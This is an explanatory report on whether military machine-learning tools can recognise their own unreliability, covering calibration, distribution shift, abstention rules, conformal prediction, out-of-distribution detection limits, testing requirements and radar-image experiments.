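# Can military AI systems tell when they are unreliable? Self-assessment, testing, oversight and fallback

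## What it means for an AI system to know when it is unreliable

Armed forces use machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples, to spot vehicles in drone video, merge intelligence reports, steer aircraft and draft plans. Most of this software consists of narrow AI tools, each built for one task or a small family of tasks. All of these tools make mistakes, but a mistake does less harm when the tool marks the case as doubtful, because a person can then look again or the unit can switch to a fallback, meaning a safe action or a simpler system. Engineers have therefore tried to build tools capable of self-assessment, which means estimating before, during or after a task how likely the tool is to get it right. People often call this "knowing what it doesn't know", which is shorthand for producing a number that may or may not track the tool's errors.

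In one US Air Force test, an experimental target-recognition program failed to recognize that it was unreliable. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the test in remarks reported by the news site Defense One in December 2021, in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well when its sensor viewed the ground at a slant and had only one surface-to-surface missile to find. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said. He considered it worse that the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

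The 90% was the program's own confidence, and Simpson gave no measured accuracy for the original sensor, so his account doesn't show that accuracy fell from 90% to 25%. The account also omits the number of images and whether missed missiles and false alarms both counted as errors. Military Times has since described the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions", although Simpson was describing a test. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders can't tell which change caused the errors. The evidence is an official's rough account of one program whose confidence stayed high while most of its answers were wrong.

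The fall in accuracy itself is unsurprising. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade's research, reports that one standard detector lost 50% of its performance and a second lost 30% when researchers moved them from ground-level photographs to aerial ones. But in the drone benchmark in *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), detectors consistently did better with the camera pointing straight down than with it tilted to 30 degrees, which suggests that overhead views are not inherently harder. The missile program therefore probably struggled because the view was new to it, though the extra missiles and the second sensor may also have made the task harder.

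### Reliability, confidence and calibration

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. A single reliability figure for the Air Force program, averaged over both sensors, would not have described its performance with either one. Competence is whether the system can meet a stated standard on a given task in its current situation. A unit that required 80% correct identifications could not have used the program from overhead, however well it performed under other conditions.

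A confidence score is the number a system attaches to an output to express how sure it is. Some scores look like probabilities and some don't. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, allows a confidence score to take any range of values, so long as a higher number generally means that the answer is more likely to be correct. For a score to serve as a probability, it also needs calibration, which is agreement between confidence and results:

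$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

If a calibrated system gives 100 detections a score of 90% each, about 90 of them are right. If only 25 are right, the scores are 65 percentage points too high, and an operator who expected 10 mistakes gets 75. The Air Force case fits this pattern if Simpson's 90% was an average score, which is the natural reading, though the account isn't explicit.

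A single wrong detection scored at 90% doesn't show that the score is miscalibrated, because about one in ten such detections should be wrong even when the scores are well calibrated. Valdenegro-Toro stresses that calibration is a property of a set of predictions, and measuring it requires many cases with known answers. A unit that has just arrived in a new area has no such set of cases from there.

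Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. A detector that is right a quarter of the time and scores every output 25% is perfectly calibrated. Its scores would rightly discourage an operator from relying on it, but they wouldn't help anyone pick out the 25 correct detections in every 100. Useful scores must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Abstention, in which a system declines to answer and passes the case to a person or another system, depends on this difference.

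### Noise and ignorance

A low score can have two different causes. For example, a thermal camera may pick up a vehicle through dust at long range, and the image may not have enough detail to show whether it is a truck or an armored carrier. Researchers call this data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from noisy sensors, ambiguous scenes and mistaken labels. More training images of the same quality will not remove it, although a better camera might.

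Now suppose the picture is sharp, but it shows a launcher that entered service after the developers collected their training images. The uncertainty now comes from a gap in what the model was trained on. This is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and more relevant training data does reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro's classroom example is a classifier trained on 100 dogs and one cat, which can classify dogs but gets many cats wrong until someone adds more cat pictures to the training data.

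It would help operators a great deal if tools reported data uncertainty and model uncertainty separately, because the remedies differ. When the uncertainty comes from the data, the operator should get another look from a better position. Another look by the same tool helps little with model uncertainty, so the operator should then stop relying on the tool for that object.

Most trained models give poor estimates of model uncertainty, largely because of how developers train them. The usual training penalty for a classifier is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Raising $p$ from 90% to 99% cuts the penalty from about 0.105 to 0.010, so training keeps pushing the score up even on images that the network already classifies correctly. A confident error brings a large penalty, but as Rudner and Toner (2024) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*,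 this discourages confident errors only on the training data, and only to some extent. The penalty does not cover objects that are absent from that data.

The output format adds to the problem because a classifier with the labels "tank", "truck" and "launcher" has to divide 100% among those three, even when the camera is pointing at a combine harvester. Rudner and Toner give the example of a postcode reader that is shown a squashed bug and must still score it as one of ten digits. Adding a "none of the above" label is difficult because developers would need training examples of everything else in the world.

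Then there is geometry. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied a very common type of network, whose raw scores follow straight lines within each region of possible inputs. Far enough from the training data, an input moving outward stays in one region, and the gap between the top raw score and the next almost always keeps widening with distance. A formula called softmax then converts the raw scores $z_i$ into percentages:

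$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With two labels, a gap of 2 between their scores becomes 88% confidence, a gap of 4 becomes 98%, and a gap of 10 becomes 99.995%. The network's confidence can therefore be highest on inputs least like its training data. Real images can't move arbitrarily far from that data, because pixel values have limits. Hein and colleagues found that extra training aimed at this problem lowered confidence on strange images without hurting results on ordinary ones.

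Self-assessment requires only that a system be less confident when it is wrong, and this can happen without any gain in accuracy. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) shows a standard image classifier misidentifying two photographs from a deliberately difficult collection, with confidence of 86.9% and 94.95%. A version redesigned to represent its own ignorance also gave wrong answers, but with confidence of 32.93% and 3.96%. These examples were chosen to illustrate the point, so they don't show how often the redesign helps.

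One popular way to measure model uncertainty is to train several networks on the same data and compare their outputs. If every network assigns 50% to "tank" and 50% to "truck", the image is probably ambiguous. If half of them assign 99% to "tank" and the other half assign 99% to "truck", the training data probably didn't settle which answer is right. The average is 50% in both cases, so only the disagreement between networks distinguishes them. But as Rudner and Toner note, the networks can also all agree on the same wrong answer, in which case the method wrongly indicates low uncertainty.

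Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, raise a deeper doubt about this whole family of methods. They argue that widely used techniques for separating the two kinds of uncertainty leave out systematic error in the model, and so overestimate data uncertainty and underestimate model uncertainty. In the missile case, that would mean attributing uncertainty to the picture when it came from a gap in the training. A later paper on why predictive uncertainty is not enough, *Position* (2026), adds that researchers define model uncertainty in conflicting ways. It cites experiments in which measures of data uncertainty were better at spotting unfamiliar inputs than measures of model uncertainty, which are designed for that task. The distinction is still a good guide to what has gone wrong, but a display that gives an operator two separate readings deserves more suspicion.

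### How war changes the data

Distribution shift is a change between the conditions a system was trained on and the conditions it is used in. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco that encounters snow when it is sent to Boston in winter. Developers can prepare for Boston if they know about it beforehand. Unforeseen shifts are the harmful ones, and they can make the system's confidence scores unreliable as well as its answers. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, observe that accurate networks often give unreliable uncertainty estimates, especially when the inputs have shifted. Their method, which raises uncertainty for inputs far from the training data, improved the estimates substantially in their tests.

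War causes most kinds of distribution shift at once. Snow, smoke, mud and new sensors change how a vehicle looks to the system, and camouflage is designed to do so. A new vehicle type is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. Jamming can corrupt a drone's position data or cut its link to the operator. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes modules sold by Ukrainian firms that let a drone finish its attack after the link is lost. Without the link, nobody can check the module's confidence score while it controls the drone.

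Some shifts leave every image looking normal. Imagine a detector that flags 90% of military trucks and mistakenly flags 5% of civilian ones. On a road where half the trucks are military, about 95 of every 100 flags are correct. On a road where one truck in a hundred is military, only about 15 of every 100 are. The detector and the trucks' appearance are the same on both roads, so a check for unfamiliar images would find nothing. Confidence scores tuned on the first road would be badly wrong on the second.

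The same pattern can also mean different things in different settings. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* gives the example of Gaza, where frequent changes of phone number reportedly helped to mark people as combatants. Civilians there also change numbers often, because they lose their phones or service in the fighting. In some countries road crews dig at night because it is cooler, and a system trained elsewhere might classify the digging as bomb-laying.

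Outdated databases are another hazard, and better image recognition does not fix them. A system can correctly identify a building, with justified confidence, and still attach a military label that stopped being true years ago. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) uses the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to illustrate how fast targeting systems pass on outdated intelligence.

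Civilian developers usually respond to distribution shift by collecting more data, but militaries often can't. They may have huge amounts of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and photographs of Russian or Chinese missiles are harder to get than photographs of pedestrians. Developers fill some of the gap with synthetic images, which reflect their makers' assumptions about what the real objects will look like. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, concludes that autonomous systems can't always be expected to perform as well in the field as in tests. In its 2021 report on the subject, Arthur Holland Michel calls their failures "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

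### The tools, and the people who judge them

How well an AI system can judge its own reliability depends on its task. Image recognition is the simplest case, because each detection has a confidence score and can, at least in principle, be checked against a correct answer. An autonomous vehicle has to estimate whether a sequence of actions lasting minutes or hours will succeed, while its own movements change its surroundings.

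A decision support system gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, and leaves the formal decision to a person. It may combine many models. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which merges satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, so an error in one stream can reach the final recommendation. Plans are even harder to score. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that in an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds and human staff wrote three in about 16 minutes, but that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Decision support systems also get less official scrutiny than weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, note that the US Defense Department's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover them,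 even when they generate target recommendations.

A language model can word the same correct answer in many ways, so a low probability for one wording doesn't necessarily indicate uncertainty about the fact. Valdenegro-Toro considers language models the hardest case for uncertainty estimation.

Developers, testers and commanders share responsibility for judging reliability. Developers know the training data and can measure calibration on it, but they seldom know where the tool will be used. Testers run the official test and evaluation process, which judges whether a system works in its intended use. Commanders decide whether today's use still resembles the one the testers had in mind. To do that, they need to know how current the training is. *The Battle with Data*, from Marine Corps University Press, urges military planners to track this. *Artificial Intelligence And War* (Kuntz, 2025) reports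 that the US Defense Department has some excellent measures for individual programs, but finds no sign of department-wide measures that would let a commander predict accuracy in the field.

The operator is the last person in the chain to judge whether an output is reliable, and has the least time to do it. An Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* argues for keeping AI to narrow uses, where people still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like and can second-guess the machine. That safeguard weakens as tools take on work too fast or too complex for people to check by eye. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, can also weaken it. An operator looking at a missile detection marked 90% has little else to go on, unless someone earlier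 in the chain has checked how often detections with that score are correct from that viewing angle.

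## What can be proved about a system's estimate of its own errors

Mathematicians have proved some facts about self-assessment that hold for any model. Each proof rests on an assumption about how the cases in which a tool is used relate to the cases its developers collected. In war, this assumption is usually the weakest part of the argument, so it deserves as much attention as the formula.

### When a tool should abstain

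Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 unit, a right answer costs nothing, and passing the case to a person costs $c$ units. If the tool's best answer has a chance $p_{\max}$ of being right, then answering costs $1 - p_{\max}$ on average, and the tool should abstain when

$$1 - p_{\max} > c.$$

Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970. If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, the tool should answer only when it has a better than 80% chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it then makes no difference whether the chance is 88% or 96%. The scores only have to fall on the correct side of the threshold, which is easier than full calibration. A commander has to set $c$, because it expresses how bad an error is compared with a delay.

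An imaginary detector has flagged 1,000 objects. Its chance of being right is 98% for each of 600 objects, 85% for each of another 240 and 60% for each of the remaining 160. Abstaining is a tenth as bad as making an error.

| Cases the tool answers | Number answered | Expected errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 112 | 11.2% | 112 |
| Those at 85% or 98% | 840 | 48 | 5.7% | 64 |
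| Those at 98% | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 52 |
| None | 0 | 0 | none | 100 |

Under Chow's rule the tool answers only the 600 easiest cases, which gives the lowest total penalty of any policy in the table. If the penalty for abstaining were doubled, answering 840 would give a lower total (80 units against 92). Whatever the penalties, a tool with useful scores can lower its error rate by answering fewer cases.

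How much accuracy the imaginary detector gains by declining cases depends on how well its scores rank them. It is right 888 times in 1,000, so if every right answer scored higher than every wrong one, it could answer 888 cases without an error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures how far a real tool falls short of that ideal. When the imaginary detector answers 840 cases, its accuracy is 5.7 percentage points below the ideal. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, because no ranking can sort images that are truly ambiguous.

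Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, and as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes, nobody has exact probabilities in practice. Suppose the unit moves to a new area, where the detections that used to be right 98% of the time are right only 70%. If the scores haven't changed, the tool still answers the same 600 cases but makes 180 errors. The total cost is 220 units, more than double the cost of refusing everything.

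Unfamiliar objects cause a similar problem. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) counts every answer about an unfamiliar input as an error. If 100 such objects appear in the original area and the detector gives an answer for 50 of them, the error rate among its answers rises from 2% to 9.5%.

The penalty for abstaining, $c$, can also change. It is low when a case is referred to a quiet headquarters, but high when two analysts already have 400 cases waiting. A drone that has lost its link cannot refer a case to anyone. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the formula in which $c$ varies from case to case, but someone still has to choose the values.

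### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee even when a tool's scores are poor. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it in the early 2000s. Instead of a single answer, the tool reports a set of possible answers, and the method fixes how often the set contains the true one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version:

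1. Set aside some labelled cases, perhaps 500, that played no part in training.
2. For each case, subtract the tool's score for the true label from 1. A large result means that the tool was badly wrong.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, say 10%. Sort the $n$ results from smallest to largest and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 500 cases this is the 451st.
4. For a new image, report every label whose result is no larger than that threshold.

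If the threshold is 0.93, a label needs a score of at least 7% to enter the set. An image that scores 80% for "tank", 15% for "truck" and 5% for "launcher" gets the set {tank, truck}. The probability that the set contains the true label, which statisticians call coverage, then satisfies

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{true label in set}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 500 held-out cases and no ties among the results, coverage is between 90% and 90.2%.

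The proof is easiest to see with nine held-out cases and a 90% target. The threshold is then the largest of the nine results. If the new case is of the same kind as the other nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest result, so the new case exceeds the threshold one time in ten. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) gives the same argument for any number of cases.

This argument holds even if the tool is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, the sets still have the right coverage, but they become large and useless. For example, a tool that always reported "tank, truck or launcher" would never miss a tank, but it wouldn't help anyone find one.

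The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Suppose 90% of the vehicles on a road are trucks and 10% are launchers. If the set contains the right label for 99% of trucks and 9% of launchers, overall coverage is exactly 90%, so the tool meets its target while missing 91% of launchers. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example, in which a model has memorized the 90% of cases it saw in training and fails on all the rest. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the basic method tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often.

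An operator would prefer a guarantee for the image on the screen. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that this is impossible without assumptions about the data. When inputs vary continuously, a method that guaranteed 90% coverage for every input would have to report sets too broad to be informative, according to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025). Developers can get a guarantee for each group of inputs, such as launchers, night images or images from a particular sensor, by setting a separate threshold for each group. They must choose the groups beforehand and have enough labelled examples of each. A 90% target requires at least nine examples per group and a 99% target at least 99, and with so few examples the sets may be very broad.

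If an operator uses conformal sets for abstention, accepting an answer when the set has one label and calling a person when it has more, the accepted answers can be wrong more often than the overall miss rate. Suppose that 100 misses are permitted in 1,000 images, and that 500 images get one label and the other 500 get all three. The three-label sets always contain the right label, so all 100 permitted misses fall among the one-label answers, and 20% of the answers that the operator accepts are wrong.

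### Conformal prediction when conditions change

The guarantee requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the sequence's probability. In the nine-case proof, if the tenth image comes from a snowstorm and the others don't, it is no longer equally likely to take any position in the ranking.

A small change in conditions can lower coverage only slightly. The usual measure of change is total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and under the new ones. It runs from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for conditions with nothing in common. If the distance is $\rho$, coverage is still at least $1-\alpha-\rho$, as *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves for its own setting. Between the two roads described earlier, where 50% and 1% of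 the trucks were military, the distance is at most 0.49, so a 90% guarantee falls to 41%, though actual coverage may be much higher.

Developers can improve on this by giving more weight to recent cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved that for independent cases

$$\text{loss of coverage} \;\le\; 2\sum_i \tilde w_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the conditions of past case $i$ and those of the new case, and $\tilde w_i$ is that past case's share of the total weight. The developer has to fix the weights without looking at the data. If the data turn out to be exchangeable after all, the weighting costs no coverage, though it effectively shrinks the sample and can make the reported ranges wider.

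Barber and colleagues tested this on 3,444 readings of electricity transfers between two Australian states, spread over two and a half years. Ordinary conformal prediction, with a target of 90%, covered 85.2% of the true values overall and far fewer during a long stretch in the middle. Weighting each past reading 1% less than the one after it raised coverage to 89.0%. When they shuffled the readings to remove the drift, the ordinary method reached 89.9%, so the drift had caused the shortfall. Coverage fell further, to 74.3%, when they fitted the ordinary method to 2020 US election data from counties in the Eastern time zone and applied it to the rest of the country.

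Sudden changes are harder. With the same 1% weighting, the proof limits the loss to $0.99^k$, where $k$ is the number of cases with known answers since the change. After 300 such cases the loss is at most 5 percentage points, but after 100 it could be 37, and just after the change there is no useful guarantee. The electricity company soon learns how much power flowed, but a targeting cell may never learn what was in the truck. A method by Gibbs and Candès (2021), described by Barber and colleagues, has the same difficulty because it widens or narrows the sets according to how often recent ones were right.

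Some newer methods need fewer labels, or none. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use unlabelled images from the new setting and treat the classifier's guesses as the true labels. They prove a minimum coverage that depends on the classifier's earlier performance and on how much the appearance of each class has changed. In tests on standard image collections, the method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets. A unit would still need to put a bound on the change in appearance, which is largely a matter of judgement without labels.

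Zhou and colleagues instead collect a small labelled sample from the new setting. They use part of it to train a second model to predict whether the original tool is right, and the rest to set the conformal threshold. This restores average coverage without assuming anything about how conditions changed, but the next cases must resemble the new sample. It also doesn't require the original training data, which could suit a military that has bought a closed product. The method is of little use on the first day, but it is probably the most practical of these approaches for a unit that can check a few hundred detections after arriving.

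No method can preserve the guarantee when a case comes from conditions nothing like those in the earlier data, as Barber and colleagues state. They leave open whether a system could detect on its own that its data have shifted too far.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a tool could reliably flag out-of-distribution inputs, it could abstain on them and the earlier guarantees would matter only for familiar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a training method can be sure of producing such a detector from familiar examples alone. The risk they want to minimize is

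$$R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar (unrelated to the miss rate above), $R_{\text{in}}$ is the error rate on familiar inputs, including false alarms, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector lets through. Detection is "learnable" if some method, given enough training data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk in every situation on a stated list. Fang and colleagues proved that no method can do this if the list includes all possible situations.

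When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no training method can produce a detector that does well in every situation. Suppose 20% of the images of real launchers are too blurred to tell apart from images of a new decoy, and every image of the decoy is this blurred. If decoys make up 5% of the traffic, the detector should accept blurred images, because accepting them gives a risk of 5% and rejecting them gives 19%. It should reject them if decoys make up half the traffic, since that lowers the risk from 50% to 10%. But the training data contain no decoys, so they are the same in both situations. Any method will therefore produce the same detector for both, and it must do badly in at least one.

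Fang and colleagues showed that even without overlap, detection can remain unlearnable for detectors of limited complexity, which includes ordinary neural networks of a fixed size. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, then proved that this can happen even with no limit on complexity. A finite training set always leaves gaps, which could contain familiar objects that happened not to be photographed or something new. A detector that rejects everything in the gaps may raise many false alarms, while one that accepts everything there may miss the new objects. They also showed that no method can keep expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in all situations without overlap. If a tenth of the inputs are unfamiliar ($\alpha = 0.1$), that limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of a detector that accepts everything.

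Changing the alarm threshold won't help either. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for detectors that only have to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

These theorems concern guarantees across a very wide range of situations, and a detector can still work well in a particular one. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a simple case in which learning is possible. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance from every familiar one, the detector can draw a ball of that radius around each training example, accept whatever falls inside a ball and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms decline with more training examples. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, we can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

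Fang and colleagues give a more general condition for cases with only finitely many possible kinds of familiar data. Learning is possible exactly when, for each kind, a single detector is close to the best possible on the familiar inputs and on every type of unfamiliar input that might appear with them. They conclude that images with clearly different content and style satisfy the requirements, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

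A combine harvester among tanks might be far enough away, but a new missile launcher built on an old truck chassis might not be. Camouflage and decoys are meant to shrink the distance, so an adversary has some control over whether the condition holds. Distance also mattered in experiments by Li and colleagues, where specialized detectors helped noticeably with very different inputs but only marginally with similar ones.

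### How many tests are enough

If a tool can't be trusted to recognize its own errors, testers can try to show that errors are rare. Suppose they want to claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or worse, the chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without an error is at most $0.999^n$. For 95% confidence, the testers need this chance to be no more than 5%:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

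So they need about 3,000 trials with no errors. The number of error-free trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the target error rate. A single error raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. The 95% means that a tool that misses the target would pass such a test at most one time in twenty, not that this particular tool has a 95% chance of meeting the target.

The same arithmetic applies to claims about confidence. To show that a tool's high-confidence answers are wrong less than once in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 high-confidence answers. The imaginary detector gave such answers in 60% of cases, so the testers would have to label about 5,000 cases in all.

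If 3,000 frames of drone video come from 30 flights, and the frames within each flight are nearly identical, they count as roughly 30 independent trials. That supports only a claim that the error rate is below about 10%. The trials must also be representative. If 5% of the vehicles in the field are a new type that the tool gets wrong half the time, its error rate is at least 2.5%, and a perfect score on 3,000 older vehicles would not reveal this. After retraining the tool, testers must start counting trials again unless they can argue that the old results still apply.

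Testing alone cannot practically show that a system is safe enough when a single failure can kill everyone on board. Civil aviation uses a target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft and 340 years with a thousand. Butler and Finelli made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and argued that statistical models of how software improves as engineers fix its faults don't avoid the problem. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that someone who starts with no strong opinion and sees a system run for a given time without failing should give it only about even odds of running that long again.

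Testers usually have some evidence before they begin, though, such as the record of similar tools or an inspection of the design. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and otherwise expects it to be 1 in 1,000 or worse. After about 830 trials without an error, the assessor can be 95% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. An assessor who starts out only 50% sure needs about 3,270 trials, so the whole saving comes from the initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini recognised that this is a problem for extreme targets, because the assessor has to be nearly convinced before testing begins. A related problem arises when a tool has just moved to a new theatre, because the record that justified the initial belief comes from the old one.

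A system's structure can also reduce the testing it needs. Two detectors that each miss 1 target in 32 would both miss the same target only about once in 1,000, if their errors were independent. Testers could then support that claim with about 117 error-free trials of each detector, instead of 3,000 of the pair. But detectors trained on similar pictures tend to fail on the same objects. If the second detector also misses a quarter of the targets the first one misses, the pair misses 1 target in 128. Butler and Finelli objected to assuming independence, because checking that assumption at very low failure rates takes as much testing as it was supposed to save. Engineers can reduce testing more reliably by separating out a small part with a simple job. A monitor that only compares an aircraft's altitude with a fixed limit may be simple enough to prove correct, which leaves the altitude sensor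 and the recovery manoeuvre to test.

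## Experiments on classifiers and language models: does confidence fall with accuracy?

No proof covers conditions unlike anything in a tool's earlier data, so researchers have to test whether its confidence drops there. Sometimes it does, but a signal that detects one kind of unfamiliar object can be useless for another, and nobody has found a way to predict which kinds it will detect.

### How the confidence signals work

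The highest class probability needs no extra computation as a confidence signal, because the network already calculates it. Suppose a network gives a radar image a raw score of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 0 for "launcher". The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%, so the tool answers "tank" with 87% confidence.

Monte Carlo dropout takes more work. During training, developers often switch off a random share of the network's units at each step, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them. They normally stop doing this once training ends. With Monte Carlo dropout they keep the random switching on and run the same image through the network $T$ times. The uncertainty is the variance of each class's probability across the passes, averaged over the $K$ classes:

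$$u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{Var}_t\!\left(p_k^{(t)}\right).$$

If three passes give "tank" 90%, 85% and 88%, the variance for that class is about 0.0004. If they give 95%, 40% and 70%, the variance is about 0.05, which suggests the answer depends on which units happened to be on.

Dropout and ensembles of separately trained networks both need several runs per image, which makes them less efficient in practice, as Yoon and Kim (2026) note in *Courtroom Analogy*. This inefficiency matters on a small drone that has to process every frame of its video.

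Distance methods need only one run of the network. Just before its final step, the network has converted the image into a list of numbers (256 in one experiment described below). Images that the network treats as similar have similar lists. Developers store the lists for the training images and measure how far each new image's list is from the nearest stored one, or from the average for each class. To set an alarm, they measure the same distance for a reference set of familiar images and choose a threshold that only 1% of those distances exceed.

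Researchers usually grade these signals by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect signal scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. A score below 50% means that familiar images tend to get the higher uncertainty. The same measure works for mistakes, where it is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one.

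A signal with a respectable AUROC can still be a poor alarm. If the uncertainty scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, a signal with an AUROC of 85% detects only about 43% of unfamiliar images when it is set to raise false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly miscalibrated tool can have a high AUROC.

### Radar images of ships and vehicles

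Synthetic aperture radar builds images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud, so navies and coast guards use it to track ships. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) tested six pretrained image models on two public collections of these images. One collection comes from a Chinese satellite with a resolution of about 1.5 metres, and the other from a European satellite with a resolution of about 20 metres. Both contain cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels.

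They first trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on the other. One classifier trained on the coarse images got 64.5% of the sharp ones right, but only because it labelled almost everything "cargo" and 64.5% of the ships in that collection were cargo ships. It recognised 99.8% of the cargo ships, none of the tankers and 0.3% of the fishing vessels. The distance and dropout signals gave little warning of errors in this direction, with a best AUROC of 58% across the six models. In the opposite direction one model reached 76%, so a test of one transfer is a poor guide to the reverse.

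Awais and colleagues then removed one ship type from the training data and checked whether each signal marked ships of that type as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Images | Ship type left out | Highest probability | Dropout | Distance to class average | Distance to overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Cargo | 63 | 52 | 60 | 55 |
| Sharp | Fishing | 42 | 49 | 66 | 58 |
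| Sharp | Tanker | 43 | 50 | 88 | 86 |
| Coarse | Cargo | 46 | 50 | 58 | 56 |
| Coarse | Fishing | 75 | 52 | 83 | 84 |
| Coarse | Tanker | 58 | 52 | 48 | 49 |

Each figure comes from whichever of the six models did best on that signal, so a navy that had to pick a model before seeing the results would probably do worse. The distance signals separate unknown tankers well in sharp images but not at all in coarse ones. The highest class probability scores below 50% in three of the six rows, which means the classifier tended to be more confident there about the unknown ships than about the ones it had learned. Dropout did no better than chance anywhere, but this was not a full test of the method because the researchers applied it only to a small final part of the network, which left most of the processing the same on every pass.

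A distance alarm can also go off when nothing is wrong. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, who work mainly at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained 50 copies of a network to recognise ten types of military vehicle. Real radar images are expensive, so they used simulated ones with heavy artificial noise added. Accuracy on real images was between 11% and 26% without the noise and between 73% and 92% with it. They compared how often the alarm flagged images as unfamiliar with how often the network classified them correctly. These are the ranges for four of the copies.

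| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise, as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from a similar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a higher angle (about 30 degrees) | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The noise-free simulated images set off far more alarms than the real images from a similar angle, yet the networks made fewer mistakes on the simulated ones. A unit that discarded every flagged image would have thrown away hundreds of correct answers. On the higher-angle images, the copy with the most alarms was also the most accurate of the four. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their alarm is not a good stand-in for accuracy.

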